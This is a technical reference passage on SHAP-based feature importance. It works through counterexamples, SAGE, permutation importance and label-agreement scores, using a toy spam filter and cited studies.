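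They found their examples with a linear program, which works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. The program searches for outputs that make one feature's SHAP values 0 on the data while two inputs that differ only in that feature get outputs as far apart as possible. One example has data on a ring, and another has data in four cells of a three-by-three grid.

A grid of that size is also small enough to work through an example by hand. Two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the data consist of four equally common points: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$. Its outputs are below, with brackets around those for combinations that never occur in the data.

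| | $x_1 = -1$ | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 1$ | (3) | 0 | (−3) |
| $x_2 = 0$ | −1 | (0) | 1 |
| $x_2 = -1$ | (3) | 0 | (−3) |

On the data, the output always equals $x_1$, so anyone who knows $x_1$ can ignore $x_2$. With two features, the SHAP value of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

Bhattacharjee and colleagues use interventional SHAP, the more common version, which fills in unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones. Take the point (1, 0):

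- With nothing known, the average output $v(\varnothing)$ is 0.
- With only $x_1 = 1$ known, $x_2$ is 0 half the time and ±1 otherwise, so $v(\{1\}) = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1$.
- With only $x_2 = 0$ known, the positive and negative outputs cancel and $v(\{2\}) = 0$.
- With both known, the output is 1.

This gives $\phi_1 = ½(−1) + ½(1) = 0$. The point (−1, 0) is the mirror image, and at the other two points all four quantities are 0. The first feature therefore has a mean absolute attribution of 0. By additivity, the second gets all the credit and scores 0.5. An engineer who dropped the lower-scoring feature would drop the only one the model needs on these data.

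The outputs of 3 and −3 in the corners cause this. Training doesn't constrain outputs for feature combinations that never occur, but interventional SHAP uses them. The fault is in the attributions rather than the averaging, because every value in the column is 0, so the range, the percentiles and every other summary would be 0 too.

The result shows that such models exist, but not that they are common. In an ordinarily trained model, the behaviour outside the data would have to exactly cancel the behaviour inside it, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Partial cancellation seems more plausible, and someone with a motive could arrange it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that earlier work used the same kind of artificial points to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

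They also collected examples of mean absolute SHAP values in recent scientific papers, and found that scientists are cautious about using them to delete features. More often, scientists use the values to choose features for closer study, such as the top 20 of 48 in a paper on physiological age and the top 4 of 32 in one on wastewater treatment. This is less drastic than deletion, but a feature with a misleadingly low value still gets no further attention.

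They fix this by including the missing combinations. Their extended distribution is the product of the marginal distributions, so each feature's value is drawn independently of the others. In the grid example, this covers all nine cells. They prove that a feature is safe to discard over all these combinations if and only if its SHAP value is 0 at every one of them.

For two features, the proof is short. Write $v_1(x_1)$ for the average output when only $x_1$ is known, and $v_2(x_2)$ likewise. If $\phi_1$ is 0 everywhere, rearranging the formula above gives

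$$f(x_1, x_2) = v(\varnothing) + v_2(x_2) - v_1(x_1)$$

If we hold $x_1$ fixed and average both sides over $x_2$, the left side becomes $v_1(x_1)$, so $2v_1(x_1)$ equals a number that does not depend on $x_1$. Hence $v_1$ is constant, and $f$ depends only on $x_2$. This averaging requires the equation to hold for every value of $x_2$, including those that never occur together with this $x_1$. In the grid example, $x_1 = 1$ occurs only with $x_2 = 0$, so knowing that $\phi_1$ is 0 on the data is not enough. The argument is much harder with more features, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie algebra to complete it.

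The repair takes a few lines of code that shuffle each column of the data independently, compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, and average the absolute values. The SHAP software needs no changes. In the grid example, the first feature's SHAP values become $-2x_1x_2^2$, which is ±2 in the corners and 0 elsewhere. The corners make up a quarter of the extended distribution, so the feature's score rises from 0 to 0.5.

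Real scores are rarely exactly 0, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and feature $j$ has a mean absolute attribution of at most ε over the extended distribution $\mu^*$. Then there is a function $g$ that ignores feature $j$ and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^*}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] < d^2 \varepsilon$$

A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the regression most people use to approximate SHAP values for arbitrary models, with an extra term for finite-sample error. The bound doesn't depend on how closely KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values, which matters because nobody has a general bound on that approximation error.

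The guarantee is weak when there are many features. A function that always returns ½ has a squared error of at most ¼ for any model with outputs between 0 and 1, so the theorem is informative only if ε is below $1/(4d^2)$. This threshold is 0.0025 for 10 features and 0.00004 for the 79 features of the mortality data that Lundberg and colleagues used.

The error is also an average over shuffled data. If a combination of values is 100 times as common in the original data as in the shuffled data, its error can count 100 times as much in an average over the original data. When features are strongly dependent, the average error may therefore be small on shuffled data but large on real inputs.

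The repair can also keep unnecessary features. The second feature in the grid still scores 0.5 after shuffling, even though $x_1$ alone gives the right output on all the data. The theorem concerns the outputs of the existing model, not the accuracy of a new model trained without the feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their method to people who already use SHAP to eliminate features, but do not recommend it as a first choice because better methods exist.

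Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic combinations by filling in unknown features only from data points that match the known ones. In the grid example, it correctly scores the first feature 0.5 and the second 0. But it can also give a high score to a feature that the model ignores. If two words always appear together and a filter uses only one of them, conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the interventional version guarantees a value of 0 for a feature that never changes the output.

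### Large values and accuracy

C has the highest mean absolute attribution in the spam table, but removing it raises the filter's number of correct predictions from 3 of 6 to 6 of 6. Removing B, which ranks second, lowers the number to 2, and removing A leaves it at 3.

No formula that doesn't use the labels could have shown this. Suppose every email's true label matched the filter's prediction. The attributions would stay the same, so C would still score 0.5, but the filter would be right about all six emails. Removing C would then reduce the number of correct predictions from 6 to 3. C can therefore have the same score whether it is very harmful or very helpful.

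Features with large attributions often help on the training data, because training usually rewards features that reduce error. They can stop helping when the data change. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures take, then simulated its use over the next three years. At first, a feature recording atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error. It gradually became less useful and eventually made the predictions worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long procedures for this condition took.

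They discovered this by computing SHAP values for the model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. A positive attribution here means the feature increased the error. They also swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall loss, but the room feature's loss attributions changed abruptly when the labels were swapped.

SAGE builds a global summary on the same idea. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, start from a model that has access only to the features in a set $S$. Its output is the expected output of the full model given those features, $f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. With a loss function $\ell$ and true label $Y$, the value of the set is the reduction in expected loss compared with knowing no features:

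$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

SAGE applies Shapley's formula to this value function. The scores sum to $v$ of the full feature set, the total reduction in loss that the model achieves. Because Shapley values are linear in $v$, each SAGE score is also the signed average of one feature's loss attributions over all samples. Cancellation was a reason to take absolute values of output attributions, but loss attributions should cancel, because errors that a feature causes in some emails should count against errors that it prevents in others.

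The spam filter has only eight sets of features, so its SAGE scores are easy to compute. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and let a missing feature contribute nothing, as before. The filter predicts legitimate mail when the sum is 0.

| Features available | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

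The features can be added in six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds three correct predictions each time. In the one order where A follows only B, it adds two. In the other three, A comes after C and adds none, because C outweighs it in every email where A could make a difference. The average is (3 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6 = 1.33 emails, or 0.22 as a share of the six emails. The same calculation gives 0.14 for B and −0.36 for C. This ranks the features A, B, C, the reverse of their order by mean absolute attribution.

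Permutation importance is a simpler measure that also uses the loss. It shuffles one column of the data, runs the model again and records how much the loss rises. Averaging over all possible shuffles of the spam table gives 0 for A, 0.14 for B and −0.08 for C.

| Measure | A | B | C | Order | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | C, B, A | no |
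| Accuracy lost by removing the feature | 0 | 0.17 | −0.50 | B, A, C | yes |
| Permutation importance | 0 | 0.14 | −0.08 | B, A, C | yes |
| SAGE | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.36 | A, B, C | yes |

Permutation importance understates how much C harms accuracy, because a shuffled C still adds ±0.5 to every email. The model then classifies the five emails without B correctly half the time, so the expected number of correct predictions rises only from 3 to 3.5, whereas removing C would raise it to 6.

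A scores 0 on both measures that change one feature and leave the rest alone, even though A alone classifies all six emails correctly. Covert and colleagues criticise such measures in general for missing interactions. In their example, two perfectly correlated, highly predictive features both look unimportant if the model is retrained without each in turn, whereas SAGE would give them equal credit.

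SAGE still isn't the right measure for every decision. An engineer who plans to remove one feature and keep the others should look at the accuracy lost by removing it. SAGE's score for A also averages in filters without C, and those filters may never exist. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Shapley values for single predictions. It argues that some subsets of features predict badly, and that a feature's average performance across all subsets may reveal little about its performance in the subsets that predict well.

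SAGE scores also depend on the choice of loss. With squared error and labels of +1 and −1, the order in the spam table stays the same, but B's score falls to −0.04. The filter labels sample 5 correctly because of B, but its output of 2.1 overshoots the target of 1. Covert and colleagues prove that the best possible model has no negative scores under cross-entropy or squared error. A clearly negative score under either loss therefore indicates that the model can be improved.

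Both measures need true labels, and a fair number of them if errors are rare. Permutation importance needs less computation than the other measure. It requires no retraining, and shuffling each of $d$ features once takes $d + 1$ passes through the data, including one for the original loss. Jullum and Redelmeier list its weaknesses as randomness and, when features are correlated, unrealistic data points. For example, a shuffled dataset may include a pregnant man.

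SAGE requires many more runs of the model, even though Covert and colleagues sample random orders of the features instead of trying every subset. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and sampling can stop once the largest standard error is, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This approach is faster than computing precise loss attributions for every sample and averaging them.

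SAGE is defined with the conditional distribution, but in practice its algorithm uses the marginal one because the conditional is difficult to sample from. This makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less. It also means SAGE, like interventional SHAP, runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur.

### Size and prevalence

B's mean absolute attribution of 0.4 does not describe any email in the spam table, since B's attribution is always 2.4 or 0. The median absolute attribution (0 for B, 0.2 for A and 0.5 for C) better describes a typical email. Every individual attribution here is correct, and the problem comes entirely from averaging them.

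Lundberg and colleagues argue for plotting all of a feature's attributions instead of only their average, because the average mixes the size of an effect with how common it is. They plotted the SHAP values of a model that uses medical measurements to predict the risk of death. Many of the measurements had little effect on most people's predicted risk but raised it a great deal for a few. A feature with a low average can therefore be extremely important for particular patients.

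The rare effects in their plots always increased the risk. They take this to mean there are many ways to die unusually early when measurements are out of range, but few ways to live unusually long. Mean absolute attribution would be the same if all the rare effects lowered the risk instead.

The average limits how many samples can have large attributions. The share of samples with an absolute attribution of at least $t$ cannot exceed $\Phi_j / t$, since a larger share would push the average above $\Phi_j$. For B, the share with an absolute attribution of at least 2.4 can be at most 0.4/2.4, or one in six, which is the share in the table. In a large dataset, even a low limit can leave room for many people with large attributions. If a feature's score is 0.01 in a dataset of 14,407 people, up to 144 of them can have an absolute attribution of 1 or more.

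Restricting the average to people with similar values of the feature isn't enough either. In the mortality model, high blood pressure, such as a systolic pressure of 180, raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older people. The predicted difference in risk between men and women also varied with age and was largest at 60.

Lundberg and colleagues separate such effects with SHAP interaction values, which divide each attribution into the feature's own effect and its joint effects with every other feature. Each row of the attribution matrix then becomes a matrix itself. They estimated that, without their fast algorithm for trees, calculating these values for their kidney disease data would have taken more than three years of processor time.

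Sometimes the total matters more than the typical case. If an engineer has time to protect only one word list from corruption and wants to limit the total change in scores across the mailbox, B's large effect on one email should count in full. For an additive filter with a baseline of 0, $n\Phi_j$ is exactly the total change in scores if feature $j$ disappears.

### Criticisms of Shapley values themselves

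The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists known limitations of Shapley values, including misleading importance scores under certain model structures and sensitivity to correlated features. Averaging removes some of these problems, but others remain in the global summary.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two binary features. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 3/2 for $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 for $x_2 = 0$. At the input (1, 1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the output of 1. But with all four inputs equally likely, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 0.25.

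The attribution is zero because the feature's effects in the two orders cancel. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the expected output by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. If it comes second, it lowers the expected output by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1.

Létoffé and colleagues call a set of scores misleading if a relevant feature gets 0 or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They give similar examples with continuous outputs, which show that the problem isn't limited to such simple models. Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function, so that $v(S)$ is 1 if the values of the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

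Whether SHAP is wrong here depends on what one wants an attribution to mean. Someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ should expect a higher output than someone who knows nothing, and SHAP is designed to credit the feature for that difference. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions about what importance means. The logical definition has assumptions too. It treats a feature that can change the output slightly the same as one that can change it enormously, and for continuous outputs someone has to decide how small a change still counts as the same prediction. But a SHAP value of 0 does not mean that a feature made no difference to the prediction, though many readers probably take it that way.

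Averaging partly solves the problem. The SHAP values for all four inputs are as follows.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Mean absolute attribution | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first feature no longer scores 0. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorem guarantees this, because all combinations occur and the model depends on $x_1$. The ranking is still questionable, because $x_2$ scores twice as high as $x_1$ even though changing either feature alone changes the output by 1 on average. Changing $x_1$ changes the output by 1.5 or 0.5, depending on $x_2$, and changing $x_2$ changes it by 2 or 0, depending on $x_1$. Taking absolute values prevents cancellation between samples, but not the earlier cancellation between orders within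 each attribution. Averaging the logical scores over the same four inputs gives the opposite ranking, with 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

Létoffé and colleagues compared how the two kinds of score rank features on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, but close to 0 on images of handwritten digits. The choice of definition therefore often matters, but the comparison had no independent standard for judging which ranking is better. So the researchers' call to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP is stronger than these experiments support, though it is reasonable for conclusions that rest on a low SHAP value for a single prediction.

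Amoukou and Brunel object that Shapley values give credit to features that a prediction does not use, even with independent features and exact computation. In one of their models, the output is $x_1 + x_2$ if $x_6 \le 0$ and $x_3 + x_4$ otherwise, with all features uniform between −1 and 1. For an input with $x_6 \le 0$, changing $x_3$ or $x_4$ has no effect unless $x_6$ also changes. But SHAP averages over all orders of adding the features, and in half of them $x_3$ is added before $x_6$, when there is still a 50% chance that $x_3$ will matter. Its SHAP value is therefore a quarter of $x_3$ instead of 0. For the same reason, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is only three quarters of $x_1$.

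These errors offset each other over the whole dataset. The feature $x_3$ gets a quarter of its value when the model ignores it and three quarters when the model uses it. Each case occurs half the time, so the mean absolute attribution is 0.25, the same as if $x_3$ got full credit whenever the model uses it and none otherwise. The two means also match when the cases are not equally likely. So for these four features, the objection applies to the individual attributions but not to their average.

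It does apply to averages over subgroups. Among inputs with $x_6 \le 0$, the mean absolute attribution of $x_3$ is 0.125, although the model never uses $x_3$ there. Amoukou and Brunel propose an alternative, R-LOCO, that doesn't use SHAP values. It measures how much the loss rises without each feature by comparing a model trained on all features with models trained with one feature left out. It then groups samples with similar rises and reports the averages for each group. In their test on this model, 97% of the time R-LOCO's top features were the ones in use, compared with 41% for SHAP and 53% for LIME.

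The figure for SHAP is surprisingly low, since the formula above implies that a feature in use should have a larger SHAP value than an unused one in five out of six comparisons. The result may therefore reflect both the flaw in the definition of SHAP values and how the experiment estimated or scored them. R-LOCO can fail too. If the output is $x_2$ for positive $x_1$ and $-x_2$ for negative $x_1$, the squared errors look the same in both cases, so R-LOCO cannot separate the groups unless it also records the direction of the errors.

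## Whether attributions agree with the label

One can check the attributions already in the matrix against the true labels by counting how often their signs favor the correct label. This takes less computation than SAGE or permutation importance, which also use the true labels.

Let $y_i$ be +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. The product $y_i\phi_{ij}$ is positive when the attribution points to the label and negative when it points away from it. The label agreement of feature $j$ is the share of its non-zero attributions that point to the label:

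$$L_j = \frac{|\{i : y_i\phi_{ij} > 0\}|}{|\{i : \phi_{ij} \neq 0\}|}$$

The labels can be the true ones or the ones the model predicts. The spam filter's scores show how much this choice matters.

| Label agreement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With true labels | 6/6 | 1/1 | 2/6 |
| With predicted labels | 3/6 | 1/1 | 5/6 |

Agreement with the true labels shows whether a feature, as the model uses it, is a good guide to the correct label. A's attribution has the correct sign in all six emails, so that sign alone would classify them all correctly, while C's has the correct sign in only two.

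Agreement with the predicted labels shows whether a feature could have driven the decisions, because a feature that pushed against a prediction cannot have driven it. C's attribution has the same sign as the filter's answer in five of the six emails. A's does in only three, because C outweighs A whenever the two disagree and B is absent. High agreement doesn't prove that a feature drove the decisions. A fourth feature that pushed every email by 0.001 towards the predicted label would score 6/6 without deciding any of them.

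This score has no standard name. Calling it "trust" would be misleading, because researchers already use that word for several other quantities and because a feature can score 100% without deserving any trust.

### Taking size into account

Label agreement counts a tiny attribution as much as a huge one. The magnitude-weighted form gives each attribution a weight equal to its size:

$$M_j = \frac{\sum_i y_i\phi_{ij}}{\sum_i |\phi_{ij}|}$$

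$M_j$ ranges from −1, if every attribution points away from the label, to 1, if every attribution points towards it. When all of a feature's non-zero attributions have the same size, $M_j = 2L_j - 1$. With true labels, this gives 1 for A and B and −0.33 for C. With predicted labels, it gives 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.67 for C.

The two forms can disagree when attributions vary in size. Suppose a feature has nine attributions of size 0.1 that point to the label and one of size 2 that points away. Its label agreement is 90%, but its weighted score is (0.9 − 2)/2.9, or −0.38. Weighting helps when many small attributions are sampling noise with random signs, but it also means that one extreme sample can determine the result.

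The weighted score doesn't show which features matter most, because it divides by the feature's own total. The imaginary feature that always pushes by 0.001 towards the prediction gets a perfect 1 here too. Multiplying by mean absolute attribution puts the size back:

$$\Phi_j M_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\phi_{ij}$$

This is the average push towards the label. With true labels, it is 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.17 for C. It equals the SAGE score for the loss $-y f(x)$, which keeps falling as the output grows in the direction of the label. B therefore ranks above A here, although A ranks first when SAGE is based on the number of correct decisions.

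### Adding up a whole row

We can also judge a whole explanation, rather than one feature, by checking whether its attributions sum to a number with the same sign as the label. For additive explanations, the share of samples that pass this check does not measure how good the explanations are. The derivation below is this reference's own.

By additivity, the attributions for sample $i$ sum to $f(x_i) - \phi_0$. Suppose the model predicts the positive class whenever its output is above the baseline $\phi_0$. The sum is then positive exactly when the prediction is positive, so (leaving ties aside) its sign is the predicted label $\hat{y}_i$. Agreement with the predicted labels is therefore always 100%, and agreement with the true labels is

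$$\frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{i : \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\textstyle\sum_j \phi_{ij}\bigr) = y_i\bigr\}\Bigr| = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{i : \hat{y}_i = y_i\}\bigr|$$

The right-hand side is the model's accuracy, which is 3/6 for the spam filter. Anyone could have computed it without any explanations.

The score therefore cannot rank additive explanation methods. Swapping columns A and C in the spam table would make the explanations wrong, but each row's sum would stay the same and the score would still be 3/6. Giving each email's whole sum to a randomly chosen feature would also leave the score unchanged. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses the same property to show that SHAP has perfect consistency, a related measure. SHAP values sum to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same explanation must have the same predicted label.

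The result changes if the baseline's output is not at the decision threshold. Suppose the baseline is an email containing B, with an output of 2.4, while the filter still predicts spam for outputs above 0. The sums in all six rows are now negative and agree with the predicted label for only two emails, although the attributions are exact. Adding 2.4, the distance from the threshold to the baseline, to every sum restores the 100%. Even without this correction, all additive methods with the same baseline get the same score, because they have the same sums. The scores for single features also depend on the baseline. With this baseline, B's agreement with the true labels changes from 1/1 to 3/5.

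LIME's scores need not add up, and neither need SHAP values when only the largest few are shown. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced LEAF (Local Explanation evAluation Framework), a set of measures for such cases. One of them, local concordance, is 1 minus the gap between the model's output and the output implied by the $K$ features shown, or 0 if the gap exceeds 1. In one example, a random forest with ten inputs gave a person a score of 0.72 for being a frequent consumer of caffeine. The four largest SHAP values implied a score of 0.67, so the concordance was 0.949. With four features, LIME's concordance averaged 0.78 over 50 repetitions.

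A gap between the sum of the attributions shown and the model's output can put the explanation on the wrong side of the threshold, so that it explains a label the model did not predict. If the attributions are 0.5, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2 and the baseline and threshold are both 0, the model predicts the negative class, but a reader who sees only the largest attribution would expect the positive one. LEAF concludes from its experiments that the $K$ features selected by LIME or SHAP are sometimes not enough to classify the sample. Agreement with the predicted label is therefore informative for shortened explanations, but much of what it measures is their length. On the caffeine data, SHAP's concordance rose with the number of features shown for all six kinds of classifier.

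### A faithful explanation of a wrong model

A filter that used only A would classify all six emails correctly, and A's agreement with the true labels would be 6/6. Multiplying that filter's output by −1 would make it get every email wrong and reduce A's agreement to 0/6. The attributions would be exact in both cases. Low agreement with the true labels can therefore come from a bad model, a bad explanation or both.

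The same problem affects evaluations that explain the score of the true class. In a model with two classes whose scores mirror each other, the attributions for one class are the negatives of those for the other, so the attributions for the true class are $y_i\phi_{ij}$. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), which studies heatmaps for image classifiers, argues that explaining the true class makes the model's accuracy a confounding factor. In its example, a network mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and an explanation of the predicted class lets a user infer that the shark's tail may have caused the mistake. The paper therefore explains predicted labels, which are also often the only labels available in practice.

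A model's error can be mistaken for a fault in the explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies SHAP to a classifier of toxic comments. On some harmless comments that the classifier labelled toxic, SHAP attributed the prediction to single words, such as swear words or political jargon. The paper counts this as a serious weakness of SHAP on misclassified comments. But if the classifier reacts to single words whatever their context, a faithful explanation should highlight them. The labels can't show whether it does, so it would help to delete the words and run the classifier again.

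One would instead need the correct attributions for each prediction. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) calls these the local ground truth and distinguishes them from class labels. It describes having them for every sample as an ideal.

### An explainer that copies the label

Suppose an explainer gives A and B the attribution $y_i$ in every email and gives C whatever is left, so that each row has the right sum. In email 1, the attributions are 1, 1 and −1.3. A and B agree with the true label in all six emails, although five of the emails don't contain B. Additivity doesn't prevent this because it fixes only the sum of each row.

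An explainer can raise label agreement even further by setting some attributions to 0. If it keeps only those that point to the true label, every feature scores 100% (6/6 for A, 1/1 for B and 2/2 for C), because label agreement ignores zeros. Anyone who reports the score should therefore also report how many non-zero attributions it is based on.

Something similar happens in practice when people explain the true class and keep only the features with the highest scores. In email 2, a spam email that the filter lets through, A has a score of +0.2 for spam and C has −0.5. If we explain the class "spam" and keep only the top feature, we keep A, and A alone gives the right answer. If we do the same for every email, using its true class, we get all six right, while the filter with all its features gets three right. The extra accuracy comes from using the true label to choose the feature.

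An explainer that uses the true label to select features can reveal that label through its selection. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled*. They study a common test that keeps the top n% of features for each sample, hides the rest, and measures the probability that a separate model gives to the true label. They prove that features selected using the true label can predict it better than all the features together, which features selected without the label could not do on average. In their illustration, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but hiding the word "denies" in "pt denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80%.

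Using the predicted label removes this advantage. The prediction depends only on the input, and Jethani and colleagues prove that explanations computed from the input alone cannot leak the true label on average. Such explanations can still exaggerate the model's confidence in particular cases. In email 2 the filter's output is −0.3, but the top feature for the predicted class is C, which alone gives −0.5. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts a patient's death with a probability of 52%. A clinician who only has time to read the passages of the patient's notes highlighted for that prediction would miss the evidence that the patient will survive.

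Their remedy is to explain all the classes together rather than one. They choose features that keep the probability of every class close to its value given the full input, and they quantify the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They compared seven methods that explain a chosen class with three that follow this principle, on clinical images, biosignals and text, and found that popular methods leaked the true label in practice.

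One can catch an explainer that copies labels only by comparing its signs with the model's behaviour. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) does this with the truthfulness measure, which slightly raises and lowers each feature's value and checks that the model responds as the attribution implies. The invented explainer gives B an attribution of −1 in email 3, but adding B to that email raises the filter's output, so the sign is wrong. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses another label-free measure, the faithfulness estimate, which compares attributions with how the prediction changes when the features change. It ranges from −1 to 1.

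### A shortcut that works on the test data

In the newsgroup example, 99% of the training posts with the header word "Posting" were about atheism. If the word always pushed the classifier towards atheism, its attribution agreed with the true label on 99% of those posts, so label agreement on similar data cannot reveal the shortcut.

Testing a model on data where a shortcut no longer works can reveal the shortcut. In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to product reviews. Each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both in the test data. If the classes are equally large and a model always treats a feature as evidence for the class where it was more common in training, the feature's label agreement is 67% on the validation data and 50% on the test data.

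They then trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. A simulated user looked at explanations of some validation reviews, marked the artificial features that appeared in them, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. LIME combined with submodular pick chose the better model more often than the other combinations of explainer and selection method. The simulated user could choose without shifted data only because it already knew which features were artificial.

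Shifted data reveal only the shortcuts that the shift breaks. If a header word doesn't occur on web pages, it has no non-zero attributions there and therefore no score. The attributions may also fail to credit the shortcut. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) planted artificial features, such as watermarks, in images and reassigned the labels so that the original content predicted the labels to a chosen degree. If the content predicts nothing, an accurate model has to use the planted feature, so the feature should get nearly all the credit. As the content became more predictive, SHAP gave watermarks clearly less credit, as expected. Other types of planted feature did not show this pattern.

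### Lopsided labels

If 90% of the labels are positive and a feature has an attribution of +0.1 in every sample, its label agreement is 90%. But the feature just adds a constant to the output and contains no information about which samples are positive.

Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, deals with this. Among the samples where the attribution is non-zero, let $p$ be the share of positive labels and $q$ the share of positive attributions. If signs and labels were unrelated, they would agree with probability $e = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. The corrected score is

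$$\kappa_j = \frac{L_j - e}{1 - e}$$

For the constant feature, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 1$, so $e = 0.9$ and the corrected score is 0. In the spam table with true labels, A scores 1, C scores −0.33, and B's score is undefined (0/0). B's perfect label agreement is based on one spam email, which isn't enough to show whether B distinguishes spam from legitimate mail.

Even after the correction, a feature can score well by chance. If positive and negative labels are equally common, a feature with random signs has a 1 in 64 chance of agreeing with all six labels. Among 1,000 useless features with six non-zero attributions each, about 16 would be expected to get a perfect score. Most words in text are rare, so a list of the words with the highest label agreement will contain many of these chance matches unless it excludes words that occur only a few times.

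### Finding features that push towards errors

Label agreement is more useful when we compute it separately for correct and wrong predictions. The true and predicted labels are the same when a prediction is correct. When a prediction is wrong in a two-class problem, they are opposite, so a feature that points away from the true label pushes the model toward the wrong one.

| Agreement with the true label | A | B | C |
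|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (emails 1, 4 and 5) | 3/3 | 1/1 | 2/3 |
| Wrong predictions (emails 2, 3 and 6) | 3/3 | none | 0/3 |

In all three errors, C pushed towards the mistake and A pushed against it. This matches the earlier finding that removing C corrects all three. The calculation uses only the matrix, the labels and the predictions, so it needs no further runs of the model.

An engineer who has only the two overall scores can recover the separate ones. Let $r$ be the model's accuracy on the samples where the feature's attribution is non-zero. The agreement on correct predictions is then

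$$\frac{L_j^{\text{true}} + L_j^{\text{pred}} - (1 - r)}{2r}$$

For C this is 2/6 + 5/6 − 1/2, divided by 1, which gives 2/3 as in the table.

A feature can score low on the errors without being harmful. When a prediction is wrong, the attributions as a whole point away from the true label, so at least some features must disagree with it. Suppose three features each point the right way 70% of the time, independently and with equal force, and the model follows the majority. Each feature then agrees with the true label in 81% of the correct predictions but only 29% of the wrong ones, although all three are equally useful. A feature is suspect if it scores much lower on the errors than other features do, and the next step is to remove it and measure the accuracy.

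For models that predict a number instead of a class, KDnuggets' *Your Features Are Important?* proposes a similar check called error contribution. If $y_i$ is the true value, the error contribution of feature $j$ is

$$E_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl(\bigl|y_i - f(x_i)\bigr| - \bigl|y_i - \bigl(f(x_i) - \phi_{ij}\bigr)\bigr|\Bigr)$$

The second term is the error after subtracting the feature's SHAP value from the prediction. A positive result means the feature increased the error on average. Unlike label agreement, this measure accounts for pushes in the right direction that go too far. Subtracting a SHAP value only approximates what the model would do without the feature, unless the model is additive.

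The article tests the measure on a model that uses 120 past returns of financial assets to predict the return of gold over 22 days. On the training data, features with a higher mean absolute attribution tended to reduce the error more. There were exceptions on the validation data, where the previous day's return of a US bond fund moved the predictions by 0.092 percentage points on average but increased the error by 0.013. Repeatedly dropping the feature with the highest error contribution led to a model with 17 features and a mean error of 1.94 on the test data. Dropping the feature with the lowest mean absolute attribution instead led to 19 features and an error of 2.04.

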